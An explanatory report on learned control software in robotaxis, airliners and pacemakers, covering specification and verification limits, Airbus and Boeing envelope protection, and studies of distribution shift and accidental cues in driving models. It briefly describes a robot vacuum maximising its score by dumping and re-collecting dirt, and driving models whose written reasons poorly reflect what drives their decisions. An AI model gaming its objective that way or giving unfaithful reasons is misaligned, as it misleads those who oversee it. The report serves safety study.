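# Learning systems that control cars, aircraft and medical implants: why they must do what their operators intend, and who is responsible when they fail

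## What learning software does in cars, aircraft and implants, and what is at stake

A learned controller is software that controls a physical device and whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data. Engineers wrote the rules in older control software line by line. Driverless taxis, which now carry passengers in several American cities, depend heavily on learned software. Airliners and medical implants use much less of it, mostly to warn or advise a person. Writers on AI safety have nonetheless grouped these machines together for about a decade, because each can kill when its software goes wrong. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introductory web page from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, groups them this way. The institute wrote that a laptop crashing or being hacked may be a minor nuisance, but that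 it matters far more that an AI system does what its user wants when it controls a car, an aeroplane or a pacemaker.

The page is undated, but its reading list includes talks from 2017, so the present wording may be a little later than the discussion it grew out of, which surrounded the institute's open letter of January 2015. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the letter as a call for research on making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out the agenda behind it, which by then had more than 8,000 signatures in support. The institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) raised the concern that AI systems would fail to do what people want because of faulty design, sabotage or following an instruction too literally. Russell and his co-authors also considered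 the potential benefits, asking what legal framework would let the public gain from self-driving cars if they halved the roughly 40,000 deaths on US roads each year.

The remark includes the pacemaker because software controls it. Even now, very little of the software in pacemakers or aeroplanes is learned.

### How a learned controller works

A pacemaker can control the heartbeat without learning. In one of the simplest pacing modes, a clinician sets a minimum heart rate, say 60 beats a minute, which means an interval of 1,000 milliseconds. A timer restarts at every heartbeat the electrode senses. If the timer runs out, the device sends a pulse to the heart. An engineer can trace each pulse to the instruction that caused it, and a tester can list in advance the intervals that should produce one.

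Nobody has written a comparable rule for picking out a child beside a parked van from camera pixels and laser echoes. Engineers instead choose a very flexible mathematical function, usually a neural network, whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers (its weights), and leave an optimisation program to find values that work. The commonest method is supervised learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines it, in *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, as learning a function that maps inputs to outputs from example pairs. In symbols, training looks for

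$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one set of recorded sensor readings and $y_i$ is the output the engineers want for it, such as the path a careful driver took. The penalty $L$ grows as the output of the function $f_\theta$ strays from the wanted one. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average penalty over all $N$ examples. The device then runs the trained function many times a second to turn new readings into a planned path or a dose, which motors or a pump carry out. The formula has no term for pedestrians or red lights, and lowering the average penalty guarantees nothing about the output for readings unlike any of the examples.

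Reinforcement learning trains software with a score instead of the desired outputs. The software acts, usually in a simulator, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more frequent.

Ordinary control software also contains many numbers, but an engineer chose them and can explain what each one does. In conventional aircraft design, engineers can trace what each piece of code must do back to what the aircraft must do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pointed out in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that this traceability is lost when software learns. A large network may do basic arithmetic with thousands of weights, and no one can trace them back to a requirement.

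The FAA also distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI. A learned system, or frozen model, stays fixed while the device is in use. Its developer may record what happens in service and train a better version, but each new version must go through safety assurance again. A learning system keeps changing in operation, so nobody can qualify each version, and the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards learning systems as a research topic and warns that they may adapt in ways that make them worse.

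Robotaxi software appears to be the frozen kind, judging from *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) by Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the best-known robotaxi service. Waymo's evaluation software flags poor driving in the fleet's records, and the company generates better alternatives as training data. A simulator then tests the retrained model, which goes out to the cars only after a safety review. The fleet's experience therefore improves the next release, not the one already on the road. Any flaw in a release is present in every car that runs it.

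### Cars: levels of automation and what the software does

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, mainly by who has to watch the road. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. In this report, "driver assistance" means Level 2. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must respond when the system signals. At Level 4 the driver doesn't have to respond as long as the car is operating within certain limits, and at Level 5 those limits no longer apply.

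Those limits are the operating domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds for which the maker intends the system. Aircraft and implants have operating domains too, defined by flight conditions or types of patient. SAE uses "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, but the robotaxis at issue are Level 4. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that no driver has to take over at Level 4, because the system should manage its own failures and bring the car to a safe stop.

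A car's automation level does not show how much of its software is learned. Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving relies largely on neural networks but is still Level 2, because a human must watch it.

Waymo's cars use learned models for nearly every step from processing sensor data to choosing a path. One network combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data to locate objects quickly. A second, slower network, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets camera images. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear, where the slower network can supply a hint to turn around. Another component uses the output of both networks to predict what other road users will do and generate a trajectory. These models are too big to run on a vehicle, so engineers train smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour and install those in the cars.

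A separate layer then checks every proposed trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents this layer as an independent backstop that applies physical limits and traffic law. It also describes the layer as AI-based, so the check does not consist only of written rules. In the 2025 account, the component that generates the trajectory also supplies signals for validating it. On this description, an object that the shared perception misses could go undetected by both the component that generates the trajectory and the layer that checks it.

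Some of Waymo's competitors train a single "end-to-end" model that turns raw sensor data directly into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that this adds risk because even the best models still hallucinate, or produce confident output with no basis. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument. Both sides rely on learned components but disagree about how to arrange them.

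People still help driverless cars through remote assistance, in which a distant person gives the car information or advice but does not steer it. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, and its software sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB found that the agent replied "No" and the car drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, without a crash.

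US law calls the formal remedy for a safety defect a recall, even if the fix is a software update that needs no garage visit. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over school buses in December 2025. In November 2026 it recalled its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles twice on one day. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. California had barred them from its freeways days earlier, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. The failure with hand signals is awkward for Waymo because, three months earlier, it had used a police officer directing traffic by hand as its example of a scene in which the slower, Gemini-trained network helps.

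### Aircraft: learned advice, designed control

Autopilots have flown airliners for long stretches, and landed them in fog, since well before modern machine learning. Autopilots and flight-control computers apply control laws, which are equations that engineers derived from the physics of the aircraft and tuned by analysis and test. A highly automated aircraft therefore need not use machine learning, and engineers still design the control laws in certified airliners.

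The clearest exception is in collision avoidance, which is closely related to flight control. ACAS X is the newest family of standards for the equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers developed its predecessor's logic by working through encounter scenarios. The FAA says ACAS X replaced that logic with weighted risk models developed through machine learning, though "learning" is a slightly loose term here. Developers model encounters as probabilities and assign penalties to collisions and needless alarms. A computer then works out the advice with the lowest expected penalty, and this advice is fixed before the equipment flies.

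The next candidates are also warning systems. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first European applications to be alerts that a landing aircraft may run off the end of the runway, followed by traffic detection. An EASA programme manager said a traffic detector might be certified in early 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. A cockpit system that organises information and compares options for the crew was among the finalists at an EASA event in Cologne in September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, quotes its maker as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker."

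European rules were still proposals at that point. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the first set covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA calls these Level 1 and Level 2, which are unrelated to SAE's levels for cars.

Learned software has flown a modified F-16 in US military trials, with safety pilots on board. The FAA wants civil aviation to gain experience with such software on experimental aircraft and small drones before using it on scheduled passenger flights.

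### Implants: adaptive, but seldom learned

Pacing still relies on timers and thresholds like those described above, with many refinements, some of which look like learning. Many pacemakers raise the heart rate when a motion sensor detects exercise, and some adjust that response over time based on the patient's recent activity. The adjustment follows a formula that engineers wrote, within limits that a clinician sets.

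In implants, learning software has entered monitoring, one step away from treatment. Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI, for example, applies trained neural networks to recordings from a small heart monitor under the skin. It runs on the company's servers after the monitor sends its data, and filters out false alarms before a clinician reads them. The monitor delivers no therapy, so an error cannot mistime a pulse, but it could hide a real rhythm disturbance from the clinician who would have acted on it.

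Adaptive deep brain stimulation, which US regulators approved for Parkinson's disease in 2025, uses an implant that measures a brain rhythm associated with symptoms and raises or lowers the current as the rhythm crosses set thresholds. In the approved Medtronic system, a clinician chooses the thresholds and the limits on the current, so it adapts without machine learning. Some research implants, however, have carried small trained classifiers.

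### How the three devices differ

| | Car | Airliner | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a human to step in | A second or two for a driver; in a robotaxi no one on board can, and remote advice helps mainly when the car can wait | Seconds near the ground, often minutes at cruising height | Practically none: each beat leaves about a second, and a clinician may see the data days later |
| Safe stopped state | Usually, though a stop in a live lane is dangerous | None in the air | None for a patient who depends on pacing |
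| Who bears the risk | Occupants and everyone else on the road | Passengers, crew and people below | The patient |
| Operator | The driver under driver assistance; the company for a robotaxi | The airline and its pilots | The clinician who programs it |
| Software updates | Over the air, to a whole fleet | Approved versions, which maintenance staff install | Usually at a clinic; server software can change without touching the implant |

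The second row gives the main reason learned control arrived on the road first. When a robotaxi's software can't handle a situation, the car can pull over, or wait while someone in another state checks the camera images. Austin showed that waiting helps only if that person gives the right answer, but the car did have time to wait for one. An airliner has to keep flying and a pacemaker has to keep pacing, so when their more elaborate functions fail, something simpler must take over at once, whether a pilot, a more basic control law or a fixed-rate backup mode. A learned component is much easier to add to such a machine as an adviser than as a controller, because the machine can keep working without it.

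The systems also differ in whether the people at risk have agreed to it. A patient can at least discuss an implant with a doctor before accepting it, and an airline passenger has chosen to buy a ticket. A cyclist in the lane next to a software-driven car has not agreed to the risk, and may not know which version of the software is driving.

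## What it means for a machine to do what its operator intends

A robotaxi company wants its cars to deliver passengers without hurting anyone, and a cardiologist wants a pacemaker to keep a patient's heart beating at a suitable rate. Engineers can't put these intentions directly into a machine, so they first write a specification, a written or mathematical statement of what the system must do, and then build or train a system to meet it. Russell and colleagues sorted the ways this process can fail into four areas of research.

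"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) distinguishes four problems. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its specification also behaves as people want ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system. Control means ensuring that people can still direct the system once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

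A pacemaker could fail on verification, validity, security or control. A timer that runs slower than specified is a failure of verification. If the timer is accurate but the specified rate is wrong for almost every patient, the problem is validity. A stranger who reprograms the implant by radio has defeated its security, and a clinician who can't switch off a harmful mode has lost control of it. Security and control can also conflict. An emergency doctor may need to reprogram the implant of a patient she has never met, and anything that makes this easier for her also makes it easier for an attacker.

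### What a proof covers

Formal verification of ordinary software has had real successes. Russell and his co-authors pointed to seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. Such a proof relies on a fixed, known model of the computer. A car or an implant works in surroundings that its designers know only in part, so a proof about its behaviour has to start from assumptions about the world. If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the theorem runs, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ:

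$$\varphi(\text{environment})\;\Rightarrow\;\psi(\text{behaviour})$$

In logic, an implication counts as true whenever its first half is false. The theorem therefore still holds when φ fails, but it then implies nothing about what the machine will do.

A system with a sound proof can still fail if the assumption φ is false where the machine is working, or if the requirement ψ is not what people wanted. Russell and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an example from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig. Someone asks a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container to clean up as much dirt as possible. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up and dump it again. Each cycle adds to the total, so the robot meets its requirement even though the floor never stays clean. The requirement should have been about the state of the floor.

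Emergency braking gives a driving example. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Let φ be that the sensors detect any stationary object in the lane from at least 50 metres away, that the brakes act within half a second, and that the tyres can slow the car by at least 7 m/s². Let ψ be that the car never touches such an object. The distance it needs to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 39 \text{ metres}$$

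which is less than 50, so ψ follows. On packed snow the tyres may manage only 3 m/s². The car then needs about 77 metres and hits the object at roughly 45 km/h, with no mistake in the proof and no bug in the code.

Even when a self-driving car's assumptions about its environment hold, such as that the road is dry, the requirement its programmers gave it may be wrong. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher on human-robot interaction, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that she had often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. The car was avoiding contact with a moving object, as it had been programmed to do.

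For a pacemaker, the assumption φ is that the electrode detects every heartbeat and nothing else, and that every pulse makes the heart contract. The requirement ψ is that no more than 1,000 milliseconds pass between beats. A frayed lead may make φ false by causing the electrode to pick up electrical noise, which the device counts as heartbeats. Each false beat restarts the timer, so a patient whose own heart has paused gets no pulse. The requirement is also too crude, because it allows a rate of 60 beats a minute at all times, which is comfortable for a patient sitting down but far too slow for one climbing stairs. The motion sensors that now raise the rate during exercise in effect correct ψ.

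In a mixed case, meeting ψ does harm only because φ is false. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report for the US pilots' union, describes an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. Its designers had made reverse thrust unavailable until both main wheels carried weight, so that pilots could not use it in the air by mistake. The aircraft skimmed on a film of water, too lightly for the sensors to register a landing. The software kept reverse thrust locked, as specified, and the aircraft overran the runway.

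### Why nobody can prove a specification right

Engineers can prove that code meets the specification ψ because both are formal, but they cannot prove that ψ captures what people want from a car, because that is not stated formally. Someone could try to write it down as a second, fuller specification and prove that ψ follows from it, but they would then have to establish that the fuller specification is right. Russell and colleagues noted that software engineers often find a correct specification harder to write than correct code.

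Engineers therefore rely on review, simulation and trials, which reveal only the errors that someone thinks to look for or happens to encounter. The same is true of φ. In October 2008 the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched the aircraft nose-down at 37,000 feet, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the cause was a faulty unit sending false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The computers compared three independent values, and if one of the two that they normally averaged jumped away from the rest, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well unless the spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, as they did that day. Engineers had not found the flaw through peer reviews, a safety assessment or simulations, and the investigators knew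 of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours.

### The further gap in a trained system

The Qantas software was conventional, and engineers wrote it to meet requirements they could read. In a trained system, the requirement must also be translated into a penalty L. The optimisation program that sets the network's weights uses L, averaged over the examples, rather than ψ. This average can be low even if the system sometimes violates a requirement that must always hold.

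Suppose a developer trains a network on a million recorded scenes, ten of which show a person stepping into the road, and sets a penalty of 100 points for driving on in any of the ten. A network that drives on in all ten adds only 0.001 points to its average penalty. If it also follows the lane better in the other scenes, by 0.002 points a scene, it scores better overall than a network that stops for all ten people, and training will favour it. The developer can raise the penalty or add more such scenes, but has to decide by how much. If the penalty is too high, the car will brake for shadows. Quanta Magazine reported that very cautious cars drive too slowly and brake so often that their passengers feel sick.

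Learning theory does offer some guarantees. In the simplest textbook version, training picks one function from a finite set $H$, and that function makes no errors on $N$ independent examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most $\varepsilon$, provided that

$$N \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

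A small network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can represent up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ functions. To guarantee an error rate of one in a million, the formula requires about 22 trillion examples. Even at that rate, a car that processes ten sets of readings a second could make an error about every 28 hours. The bound is very pessimistic and real networks usually do much better than it can guarantee, but their good performance isn't proof of a low error rate. Russell and colleagues likewise objected to the sample sizes, and to the assumption that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Distribution shift (a difference between the situations in training and those in use) breaks that assumption.

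Russell proposes that instead of being given a fixed objective, machines should start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Quanta Magazine described a simple game that his group used to show the advantage. A robot can book a woman an expensive hotel room, which it estimates is worth between −40 and +60 to her, or do nothing, which is worth 0. If every value in the range is equally likely, booking without asking is worth +10 on average. If asking has no downside, asking her first is worth +18 on average, because she will turn down the bookings she would have regretted.

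This result is attractive for hotel rooms because there is time in the game to ask a question, the woman knows what is good for her, and her answer affects nobody else. Cars, aircraft and implants often lack at least one of those conditions.

### Why the demand is stronger for physical devices

The harmful command on the Qantas flight lasted less than two seconds. The ATSB judged the crew's response timely and appropriate, but no response could have been quick enough to keep people without seat belts from hitting the ceiling. When a device acts this fast, human control can't make up for a mistake in verification or validity, so the designers have to get the intention right beforehand.

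The harm may also be permanent. Most software companies release a product, watch what goes wrong and send out a patch, which is a poor method if someone may die before each fault is discovered. In some devices even the fallback mode is irreversible. Battery problems can put certain Boston Scientific pacemakers into Safety Mode, which is meant for critical failures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that a device can't leave this mode and may fail to pace the heart properly while in it, as quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall of Boston Scientific pacemakers*. Doctors then have to replace the device.

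If every car in a fleet uses a braking rule with the wrong φ, the first snowfall can expose the error in all of them on the same morning, whereas a driver who misjudges a snowy road endangers only the people nearby. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers* shows how large implant recalls can be. By 18 March 2026 the manufacturer had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the issue behind its latest correction, according to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* (2026). One software correction can also repair a whole fleet. Airbus, for example, redesigned its angle-of-attack algorithm after the Qantas accident.

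Bystanders never agreed to the risk. They never agreed to human drivers either, but the public sets conditions on human drivers through licences, traffic law and insurance. Bystanders' lack of consent is therefore a reason for public limits on what the machine may do, but not for obeying the operator, who exposes them to the risk.

### When the operator is wrong

A machine can do what its operator intends and still cause harm. Operators make mistakes, as Waymo's remote agent did with the school bus in Austin. They can be reckless, like a driver who presses the accelerator while the car's driver assistance is steering. A company may want faster trips than the speed limit allows, and a passenger may want to get out where stopping would block an ambulance. An operator may also intend harm, like a driver who aims a car at a crowd. Quanta Magazine noted that Russell's list of difficulties left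 out the preferences of bad people.

"What the operator intends" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the command just given or the purpose behind it. A pilot who pulls back on the stick to clear a mountain wants to climb, but pulling too hard will stall the wing and reduce its lift. Blocking part of the command may be the best way to serve the purpose. Airliners have done this since 1988, so they are the best available test of when a machine should overrule the person in charge.

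### Flight-envelope protection at Airbus and Boeing

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, so engineers can program the computers to keep the aircraft inside the envelope. These programs are conventional control laws and involve no learning.

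Airbus puts hard limits on what pilots can make the aircraft do. The FAA's approval conditions for the A350 (FAA, 2014) describe a normal mode that prevents the nose from rising more than 30 degrees or dropping more than 15, and the aircraft from banking more than 67. The system also caps the load factor, the aircraft's lift as a multiple of its weight, so pilots cannot exceed the cap by accident or on purpose. The FAA required that pilots still be able to reach 2.5 g (two and a half times the weight) at ordinary speeds with the flaps retracted. FAA engineers acknowledged that some pilots were used to being able to exceed the design limit in extreme emergencies.

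Boeing's 777 has soft limits. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a Boeing engineer's account of the flight control system, distinguishes "protection", which deters a pilot from crossing a limit, from "limiting", which prevents it. When a 777 pilot tries to bank too steeply, the control wheel becomes much harder to turn, but the pilot can still turn it by pushing harder. The pilot can also turn off the flight computers with a guarded switch. In a statement from the Farnborough air show, Boeing (2000) said that pilots, not computers, should have final authority. The statement was also a sales pitch and listed savings in training costs.

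Supporters of soft limits often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about six miles over the Pacific in 1985. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) reports that the crew exceeded 5 g while recovering, tore off parts of the tail and landed safely in San Francisco. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have prevented that pull. John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that an Airbus would have given up altitude to keep its speed and would never have entered the dive. Both arguments are hypothetical. Lauber's stronger argument was that few airline pilots ever experience anything near 2.5 g, and that no data existed to support the training and procedures an override button would need.

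Rogers reported test flights by the pilots' union in which pilots pulled up as if to avoid the ground, in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777. The 777's soft limits, which pilots can override, gave no clear performance advantage. Pilots in the Airbus reached the target manoeuvre faster and more consistently because they could pull the stick all the way back without worrying about a stall. The evaluators still preferred soft limits, a judgement they called subjective, because a pilot might one day need the aircraft's full capability in a situation its designers had not foreseen. The performance result is more persuasive than this preference because it went against the union's own position, but it covers only one kind of emergency.

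Airbus (2023) reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. Those aircraft are also newer in many other ways, so the figure is only weak evidence that the protection works. Because it covers Boeing's 777 and 787 as well as Airbus aircraft, it is no evidence about whether pilots should be able to override the protection.

The ditching of US Airways Flight 1549, an A320 that lost both engines to geese in January 2009, supports both sides. In the last 50 feet above the Hudson River, the captain pulled the stick fully back to raise the nose and soften the impact. The NTSB found that the aircraft's stall protection had weakened his command even though the wing was still about 3.5 degrees short of its maximum angle, but also that it had let him pull fully back without risk of a stall. All 155 people aboard survived. Airbus had not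 taught pilots about the weakening effect, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, and the investigators recommended that airlines teach it but did not ask for an override.

Hard limits seem hardest to defend when sensors fail. Nine years before the Qantas accident, Rogers warned that faulty angle-of-attack readings could lead a computer to act on a stall that wasn't happening, and argued that pilots needed a way to override it. The accident confirmed the danger, but it also showed that an override isn't always enough, because no pilot could have found and pressed a button in under two seconds.

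### A more defensible demand

American regulators have approved both designs. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) for the Airbus A321neo XLR allowed a protection whether or not pilots could override it. They required that the protections not unduly restrict manoeuvring, interfere with what pilots need to do in an emergency, or hinder recovery if the aircraft leaves its envelope anyway. The pilots' union supported the conditions.

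A device should carry out the purpose behind its operator's instructions and overrule the operator only at limits that protect everyone else and that public authorities have been able to examine. The operator should know beforehand where those limits are and how the device behaves there, which the captain over the Hudson did not, and should keep enough control to deal with an emergency that the designers missed. How difficult a limit should be to override depends on whether the operator or the device is more likely to be wrong in the seconds available, and on who would be hurt. For example, the case for a strict limit is stronger when it protects pedestrians from a reckless driver than when it protects an airframe from a pilot trying to avoid a mountain.

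Such limits are harder to build into a car than into an airliner. An airliner's instruments measure bank angle and load factor directly, and the Qantas accident still happened. A car that blocked the accelerator whenever a person stood in front of it would need a trained network to recognise the person. If the network mistook a plastic bag for a child while the car was on a level crossing, the car could leave its driver in the path of a train, even though the rule it was following was sound.

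## What controlled experiments show about behaviour outside the training conditions

A network's training examples largely determine whether it confuses a plastic bag with a child. Before training, developers usually set aside some of their examples, then measure the finished model's errors on them. If conditions in use differ from those in the examples, which is called a distribution shift, the measured error rate can be a poor guide to how the model will perform.

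If $P$ is the source of the training and test examples, the test estimates the average penalty

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

The risk to pedestrians depends on $R_Q(f)$, the same average over $Q$, the source of the situations the car meets in use. Suppose a network misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% by night. If 95% of the pedestrians in the test recordings appear by day, it misses about 2% of them. With the same weights, it misses more than 10% if half of the pedestrians it meets in use appear at night.

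That shift is mild because the network's training examples included darkness. More severe shifts involve things the examples never contained. On a real road, the weather, the traffic and the street all change together, so it is hard to tell which caused a failure. An experimenter can change one and hold the others constant.

### Accidental cues

Road works usually have a warning sign, a row of cones and an obstruction. If all three appear together in every training example, a network can learn to change lanes when it detects any one of them. The obstruction is the reason to change lanes, while the sign and the cones are accidental cues that only accompany the right action in training.

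In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) looked for such cues in seven learned driving models. They built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a simulator widely used in driving research. The two routes in a pair share a road, traffic and destination. One contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other contains the same situation with one deliberate change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian.

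| Model | Main input | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion (vision-language) | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo (vision-language) | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
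| Rule-based expert (not learned) | Exact object positions from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The learned models' success rates fell by an average of 15 percentage points on the changed routes, a relative drop of 22.8% from the familiar routes. The rule-based expert's score shows that a car can complete them, but not that rules work better than learning, because the researchers had extended the expert's rules to cover these scenarios.

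The road-works routes showed that the systems relied on particular cues. Gerstenecker and his co-authors combined success rate and driving quality into a score out of 100. When they removed the main warning sign but left the obstruction, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0. When they removed the cones but left the sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object, so poor perception can't explain its failure. It had learned to change lanes in response to the cones. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, apparently because the mailbox was small and stood where a cone might.

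In another test, the researchers put a wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. The four strongest models' scores all fell from about 100 to 0. One of these models, TransFuser++, has lidar, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of the picture on it.

When the models only had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar ahead, the four strongest lost an average of 7.2% of their combined score. They lost 53.6% when the situation called for behaviour that was rare in training, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road. They seem to have learned to brake for many kinds of object, but not what to do when there is no way through.

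### The driver's last action as a cue

A driver's last action is also an accidental cue, because the next one usually resembles it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the danger with an imaginary car whose camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained to imitate the driver can predict braking very well from the light alone. But once the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light doesn't start braking. Covering the dashboard during training would make the network a better driver, even though it would have less information.

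De Haan and his co-authors tested the idea on simple control tasks and video games, training identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without a display of the previous action. In Pong, the network with the display predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but played the game worse. They also pointed to an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path scored better on held-out recordings than one that didn't, but averaged 6.49 collisions against the other's 3.38. The results varied a lot from run to run, so the ratio is uncertain.

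They proposed experimenting on the cue itself. If someone switches the brake light on and off and the expert's braking doesn't change, the light is not a cause of braking. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, so they trained one network to represent all of them and used trial runs or questions to an expert to choose one.

Later researchers narrowed the problem but did not eliminate it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) dealt only with copying the previous action, and needed no trial runs. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) still described end-to-end models that drive "by inertia", relying on the car's own motion when they should use the scene. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is a separate problem or a distribution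 shift created by the controller's own feedback. Either way, each version of the problem has needed its own fix or costly questions to an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one version works on another.

### Driving models that give reasons

Vision-language models process images and text together, and some driving versions write out their reasoning before they choose an action. Developers hoped that reasoning about causes would stop the models from relying on coincidental cues. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested this on five small open models. Two versions of each model were trained on accident videos. One version had to reason about what would have prevented the accident before deciding whether to stop, slow down or carry on.

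The researchers then edited the moments before each collision to hide the object that caused it, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was hidden, but most of the models changed theirs about equally often whichever was hidden. Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the reasoning step changed 52% of its decisions when the cause was hidden, 55% when an irrelevant object was and 52% when only background was. The test shows that a model's written reasons are poor evidence that it has found the cause. It doesn't prove that the model relies on a particular wrong cue, because a model that changes half its decisions when a patch of background is hidden may simply be unstable.

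The reasoning step did make the models more cautious. On ordinary clips with no accident, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time with the step and 25% without it. In a separate test on normal driving, a model trained with this kind of reasoning moved at least 30 centimetres sideways in 3% of cases, compared with 9% for a version trained without it. Most recorded driving in that test goes straight ahead, so a model can improve its average score by turning less often, including when it should turn. Oh and Lee suggest that this may explain some of the benefits that earlier papers reported. They also warn that their findings may not apply to closed or specialised driving models.

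### Models that test alike and behave differently

Accidental cues also occur in medicine. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so a network had to use it to get the best possible test score. Training can go wrong even without such cues if the procedure is underspecified, meaning that it can produce many models with equally good test scores. The scores then can't determine which model the developer gets.

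In a simple model of an epidemic, parameter values that fit the early data equally well can predict very different peaks. Infections at first grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious, so early case counts determine only this difference. If it is 0.2 per day, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ fits the counts as well as $\beta=1.2$ with $D=1$. With the first pair, the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second, about 1.5%.

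Training can leave much of a neural network's behaviour undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights. The copies scored almost identically on the standard test, at 75.9% with a spread of about a tenth of a percentage point. Their scores varied much more on images that differed systematically from the training images.

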